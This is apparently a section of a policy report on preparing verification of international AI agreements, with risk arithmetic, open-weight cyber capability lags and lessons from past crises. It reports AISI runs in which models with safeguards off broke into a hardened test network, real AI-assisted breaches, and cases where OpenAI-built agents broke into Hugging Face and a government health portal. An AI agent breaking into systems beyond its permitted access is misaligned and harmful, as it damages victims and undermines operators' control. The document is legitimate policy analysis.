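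$$0.4 \times 89 - 25 - 0.6 \times 5 \approx 8$$

The staged plan gains $8 million on average, while building everything at once loses $72 million. The staged plan saves fewer months, but governments avoid paying for a large inspectorate that has little to inspect.

In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, the venture investor Tewari (2026) models a firm that can adopt AI fully, run a pilot or wait. The pilot beats waiting only if the skills it builds have an expected value greater than its cost, so uncertainty about the future isn't enough to justify one. In the staged plan, the core team has an expected cost of $28 million and gives governments a 40 per cent chance of an $89 million gain, which is worth about $36 million. This margin is narrow, and if closing the team cost more than about $18 million, governments would do better not to start it.

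Tewari also finds that faster progress in AI can make immediate full adoption less attractive if the early system can use only a small part of later improvements. Governments could apply this to equipment, since secure rooms and trained staff can serve several generations of tools, unlike a sensor designed for one type of chip. His model leaves out competition, though, so it doesn't account for a rival state that refuses to take part or builds its own system first.

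The example also assumes that the future becomes clear after two years, but officials may still disagree then about which tool is winning. A team with employees and political supporters may also be hard to close, though fixed-term contracts would make that easier. Winter and Bullock suggest another way to limit permanent staff, a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts whom the US government could call on in an emergency.

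### Five practical tests

No government will have reliable figures for this formula, but it can still ask questions that correspond to the main terms.

- Would the component be useful with several different tools? This raises the chance that it fits.
- Would it take a long time to build later? If not, preparing it saves few months.
- Is it cheap to keep ready?
- Is it useful before anyone activates an agreement? Then some of the money is well spent even if no agreement follows.
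- Is it easy to close? If so, a mistake costs less.

The formula doesn't account for opportunities that disappear over time. Two of the steps that Harack and colleagues recommend are urgent for this reason. One is to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment, since the owner of a data centre built beside such equipment may later have to move the computers in a hurry. The other is to track AI chips, even if each government keeps its records to itself for now, because recording a chip when it is sold is much easier than searching for it years later.

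Their other recommendations are mostly about knowledge. States could do the following without a partner:

- pay for research
- support open standards
- offer large rewards to outsiders who find weaknesses in verification schemes
- develop their own AI tests and keep part of the content secret.

Governments could let academics and civil society groups discuss the technical problems with their counterparts in other states, and consider when officials should join. These exchanges cost very little and would help with almost any tool. They are also slow to replace, because researchers need years to develop shared methods.

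Baker and colleagues concentrate on technical problems that are hard, important and neglected. They left out technology that governments could easily abuse, such as lie detection. Their list includes software that checks whether network traffic matches a declared job, small computer clusters that both sides can guard, and tamper-proof enclosures for servers. Much of this work is unusual even for security specialists, who normally trust at least the chip designer, the manufacturer or the cloud company. Here, a government could enlist all three against the inspectors.

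Build time is a weaker reason to start whistleblower programmes early, because governments could set them up at short notice. The best reason to start them now is that they are useful at home whether or not there is an international agreement.

### A suggested order

The ratings in this table are judgements based on the five tests. Steps with the same number can go ahead together.

| Order | Step | Useful with several tools | Slow to build later | Cheap to keep ready | Useful before activation | Easy to close |
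|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate AI sites from weapons work | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Little | No, but little harm if unneeded |
| 1 | Record where AI chips are | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Incident reporting and a channel | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | A law on inspections that stays dormant until a treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | Technical exchanges between researchers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
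| 3 | Joint tests, pilots and attacks on the equipment | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly |
| 4 | A core inspection team | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | With fixed-term contracts |
| 5 | A full inspectorate and mass-produced sensors | No | Yes | No | No | No |

The order shows when to start each step, not how much to spend on it. Joint testing comes third but should probably get more money than all the earlier steps combined, as it did in the worked example. The earlier steps are cheaper, and most don't need the other side's agreement.

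The incident channel already has political support but still needs practical work. In early October 2026, the United States was still planning to propose an emergency notification system (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). The White House's announcement gave no starting date, according to the Greek trade publication InfoCom (*ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

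In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks the channel will probably need its own technical staff, as well as domestic rules requiring companies to report incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Each government could set up its own reporting system now, and that system would be useful even if the channel failed.

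The dormant law ranks high even though it is useless until a treaty exists, because legislatures are slow and an enacted law costs almost nothing to keep.

Joint testing may be easier to begin than its place in the table suggests. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that sharing test methods was already an aim of the Shenzhen talks. If China is willing, the two sides could start joint tests before Congress passes any law on inspections. A government can change the order when a partner makes a good offer, because the partner may not stay willing to cooperate.

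The table leaves out powers to shut down another country's AI systems remotely in an emergency. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify joint systems for detecting and responding to such emergencies, and rate whether they could after five years of serious effort as only "maybe". An adversary could also use a shutdown mechanism as a weapon. Because a mistake would do serious harm, governments should not build one until they have much more experience with ordinary monitoring.

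People who accept all these ratings could still choose a different order, because the table gives the tests equal weight. A government that expects no agreement for ten years should give more weight to upkeep and usefulness at home. One that expects an agreement next year has no time to build in stages. Harack and colleagues think a crash programme could make a few key data centres verifiable in about a year, while a more robust system covering more chips would take one to three years of intense effort. It would make sense for a government with so little time to order sensors for those few sites before the pilots finish, and accept that it might have to replace some of the sensors.

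## Whether preparation can outpace misuse by a single actor

Sensors at a few key sites will prevent a catastrophe only if governments install them before someone causes one. In the earlier example, preparation cut the time to joint use from 72 months to 12. Whether 12 months is quick enough depends on how likely catastrophic misuse is, whether leaders would use the agreement, and which attackers it would reach.

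### The race in numbers

Suppose there is a constant 1 per cent chance each month that someone uses AI to cause a catastrophe. The figure is only an illustration, because nobody knows the real one. The chance of at least one catastrophe in *t* months is

$$1 - 0.99^{t}$$

This comes to 11 per cent over 12 months and 51.5 per cent over 72. The difference between them overstates what preparation achieves, because misuse doesn't stop when an agreement takes effect. A fairer comparison covers the same 72 months in both cases. If joint use begins after 12 months and halves the monthly chance from then on, the 72-month risk is

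$$1 - 0.99^{12} \times 0.995^{60} \approx 34\%$$

Preparation then removes about a third of the risk. This comparison still slightly overstates the benefit of preparation, because the 72 months end just as the unprepared agreement would start to help. Over ten years, the risk would be 48 per cent with preparation and 62 per cent without.

Leaders may also decide not to use what they have prepared. If there is only a 30 per cent chance that they activate the agreement, the 72-month risk is

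$$0.3 \times 34\% + 0.7 \times 51.5\% \approx 46\%$$

A promise that governments make and then break, as they did over troops for Rwanda, counts here as no activation.

| Monthly chance of catastrophe | 72-month risk without joint use | With joint use after 12 months | With a 30% chance of joint use after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7% | 4% | 6% |
| 1% | 51.5% | 34% | 46% |
| 5% | 98% | 88% | 95% |

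If the monthly chance of a catastrophe is as high as 5 per cent, the chance of one in the first 12 months is 46 per cent, and an agreement that only halves the risk after that would not change much.

Once governments have prepared, political will matters more than extra speed. In the 1 per cent case, eliminating the remaining 12-month lag would lower the risk from 46 per cent to 45 per cent, while doubling the chance of activation would lower it to 41 per cent. But if governments hadn't prepared, even complete political will would achieve nothing within the 72 months, because they would still be negotiating, hiring and installing.

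Measures that need no agreement can reduce risk as much as an agreement that may never take effect. If better security by companies and governments immediately cut the monthly chance of misuse from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent, the 72-month risk would be 44 per cent. That is slightly lower than the expected risk with an agreement that has a 30 per cent chance of halving the monthly chance a year later. Forethought lists AI tools for information security among the applications worth speeding up, partly because they could limit the spread of powerful models. Governments can work on an agreement at the same time.

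### How soon others catch up

Dangerous capabilities spread to small attackers mainly through open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, change and run privately. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of around three months in October 2025, so the overall gap hasn't obviously narrowed.

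Skill at cyberattacks seems to spread a little more slowly. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, and the 7-month figure from simulated networks, where the Chinese model GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Epoch AI found a lag of 6 to 7 months on its cyber index in October. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, agrees that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out, but rates it well below the strongest closed American models.

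All these lags are shorter than the prepared adoption lag. Suppose a working verifier and a newly dangerous closed model appeared in the same month. Open-weight models would match the dangerous one after 4 to 7 months. Prepared governments would begin joint verification after 12 months, which is 5 to 8 months late, and unprepared governments would be 65 to 68 months late. If installing the sensors took 24 months, as it might, even prepared governments would be 23 to 26 months late.

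Preparation therefore can't keep up with any one generation of models in this example, but it can help with later ones. If an agreement is already in use when a company starts training a model, inspectors can check that model from the beginning. Preparation can't restore control over open-weight models that companies have already released. The developer of a closed model can improve its safeguards, ban users or withdraw it, but as AISI points out, an open-weight release permanently gives up these options.

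The hardware is also getting harder to monitor. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. Inspections of large data centres would not detect someone running such a model on a consumer chip.

The lag between open-weight and closed models could still grow. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had ever measured, and it is unclear from AISI's results whether open-weight developers will be able to repeat them.

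### What attackers can already do

AISI's latest test gives an idea of which capabilities may spread next. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the institute had three OpenAI models try to break into a simulated company network. Security experts had helped harden the network and hadn't planted a weakness for the models to find. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

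OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open-weight models stay 6 to 7 months behind, people could download a comparable model in March or April 2027, without the public version's safeguards.

The test has important limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

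But attackers have already succeeded against real organisations. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four of the first five confirmed attacks with AI agents in Switzerland succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. In *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs*, Cimpanu (2026) describes a single campaign that stole keys and other credentials from more than 400 organisations. He also reports AI attacks on Canadian government networks and an investigation into AI hacks at US federal agencies.

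Attackers need less skill than they used to. Anthropic says frontier models have largely removed the shortage of expertise that once slowed attacks on known software flaws. In November the FBI warned about an open-source platform that lets people with minimal technical expertise run several complex intrusions at once. Some intrusions gained privileged access in under three hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). The developer took the platform offline in October after reports of abuse, but copies kept spreading. The platform can also use closed frontier models, so attackers don't always have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up.

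None of these attacks was a catastrophe. They are good evidence that attackers adopt new AI tools within months, but poor evidence for any particular figure in the calculation. The chance of a year without a catastrophe would be 89 per cent if the monthly risk were 1 per cent, and still 54 per cent if it were 5 per cent, so one such year rules out very little.

### States, companies and small groups

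An agreement that halves the overall risk wouldn't halve every kind of misuse. The table uses invented figures to show one way the overall risk could be halved.

| Who misuses AI | Share of the risk | Cut by the agreement | How the agreement reaches them |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 30% | 60% | Inspections, if the state has joined |
| Companies | 30% | 80% | National law and inspections at known sites |
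| Small groups | 40% | 20% | Only through limits on which models companies release |

If small groups caused 80 per cent of the risk and the other two 10 per cent each, the same agreement would cut the total by only 30 per cent. The 72-month risk would then be 42 per cent instead of 34.

Companies are the easiest actors to reach. Few can train a leading model, and those that can have large buildings and a lot of money to lose. Some of the harm they cause is accidental. VOA mentions nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and an OpenAI agent that, according to Australia, breached a government health data portal. Companies have their own reasons to prevent such accidents, and might welcome rules that require their rivals to take the same precautions.

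States that join may keep using AI in ways the agreement doesn't cover, particularly for spying. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) describes operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September 2026, including chip suppliers and defence bodies. Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks believe one person or a small team ran them all with Chinese open-weight models. They judge, with moderate confidence, that the operations were meant to collect intelligence for China or someone linked to it. A limit on large training runs wouldn't have stopped this campaign. If investigators can't tell whether a small team works for a government, the other party can't easily accuse that government of a breach.

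Small groups don't sign agreements or need a large data centre, so an agreement can reach them only by stopping companies from releasing dangerous models. But Beijing promotes open release. President Xi has urged countries to use open-source AI and proposed an open-source community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). American policy also has a gap, because the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' cyber risks apparently leaves out open-source models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

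Limits on release would also deprive defenders of useful tools. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

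A delay might be easier to accept than a ban. If developers had to wait six months before releasing the weights of a model that passed an agreed cyber threshold, the lag would grow from 4–7 months to 10–13 months. That is about as long as prepared governments need in the example. In the meantime, defenders could use the strongest closed models to find and fix their own weaknesses. China could impose such a delay on its companies under its own law, but it would give up an advantage unless American developers had to wait too.

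### What crises activate

Chatham House wants mechanisms ready before a shock because leaders who won't act now may act after one. It studied three crises, chosen to cover different kinds of response.

In 2007–08, banks were failing in all the major economies at once. Central banks and finance ministries already had the powers and staff to respond, so they could quickly provide emergency loans and guarantees. Governments also turned a forum of finance officials into the Financial Stability Board, which still monitors the financial system.

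The WannaCry attack infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new but had enough technical credibility to coordinate the national response, although an independent researcher stopped the attack by buying a domain name. Little changed internationally afterwards. Chatham House attributes this to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a prepared procedure.

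COVID-19 fits the argument less well, because the World Health Organization was prepared but had no power to make governments cooperate. It had binding health regulations, an emergency committee and a procedure for declaring an emergency, and it used them all in January 2020. Governments then mostly acted independently. Chatham House blames the organisation's weakness, along with politicised expertise and disputes over who was at fault.

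Three cases also can't show which cause mattered most. Chatham House says the response in 2008 succeeded because it met four conditions at once:

- The crisis harmed all the major economies.
- Capable institutions already existed.
- People understood the cause.
- A few officials had the authority to act.

The response to COVID-19 did not meet these conditions. Because the conditions were either all present or all absent, the comparison can't separate the effect of existing institutions from the effect of shared harm. If shared harm was what mattered, preparing institutions would have helped much less than Chatham House suggests.

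Chernobyl, which Chatham House mentions only briefly, is probably a better guide. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted two binding conventions, one on early warning of nuclear accidents and one on emergency assistance. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, so the negotiators had something to work from. The conventions only require governments to warn and help one another. A convention on the safety of reactors took until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports rather than on compulsory inspections. After an AI disaster, governments might likewise agree quickly on a duty to report incidents but take much longer to agree on access to data centres.

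Chatham House expects crises to produce the most cooperation when they have a clear cause and hurt all the major powers equally, and the least when their origin is disputed and there is someone to blame. Deliberate misuse is likely to cause the second kind of crisis. If attackers used a Chinese model to shut down American hospitals, Washington would have a reason to blame Beijing, which could deny any involvement. An accident that damaged both countries would do more to encourage cooperation.

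The crisis that persuades leaders must also come before the catastrophe and be smaller than it. Suppose a warning incident has a 2 per cent chance of happening each month and always leads leaders to activate the agreement, with joint use beginning 12 months later and halving the risk of catastrophe. The risk over 72 months is then about 45 per cent, only slightly lower than if the agreement had a 30 per cent chance of being activated today. The wait for the warning alone would average 50 months, and preparation can't shorten it.

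### Would ready tools change leaders' minds?

Working tools might make leaders more willing to act, although the calculation so far has treated political will as separate from preparation. Participants at the Berkeley workshop on verification disagreed about this. Some argued that many people who consider the AI race reckless still want to continue because they fear a rival will go ahead if they stop, and that reliable verification would directly address this fear. Others thought that governments currently consider faster AI worth the risk, so the ability to verify a slowdown wouldn't by itself make them want one.

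In the illustration, the two sides of the disagreement imply 72-month risks about five percentage points apart. If ready tools doubled the chance of activation from 30 to 60 per cent, the risk would fall from 46 to 41 per cent. If they had no effect on leaders, it would stay at 46 per cent.

The answer may differ for the United States and China. Chatham House judges that China can't accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Better tools could largely meet that objection, since the designs under development would release only hashes and simple verdicts. Chatham House also argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry through an international agreement when it can regulate at home if it wants to. Better verification tools won't create that incentive, though a serious incident might.

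Evidence from arms control supports both views. Better verification helped produce the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still hasn't entered into force, even though it has a working monitoring network.

At present, a lack of political will seems to be a bigger obstacle than a lack of tools. Inspectors could count chips at declared data centres with existing methods, yet neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly offered to let the other do so. Those who see tools as the main obstacle could fairly reply that a chip count reveals too little about what the chips are doing to justify the intrusion, but a government that wanted an agreement would probably have started with something this simple.

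By early December 2026, neither the US nor the Chinese government had accepted a slowdown. In Shenzhen, President Trump rejected "globalist" regulation and ruled out "anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he said its "bad elements" needed careful management, according to The Daily Jagran. The incident channel and the understanding on military AI don't limit what either country may train. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks September's limited results may have been close to the most the relationship allows. According to VOA, he told a panel that China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks on cooperation.

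Leaders could still change their minds quickly, so even Berkeley participants who doubted that tools would persuade anyone could support building them. If governments became convinced of the danger with little time left, their ability to act at all might depend on research that was already finished.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If either offered to open one commercial data centre for a chip count, that would be much better evidence of political will than another statement about guardrails.
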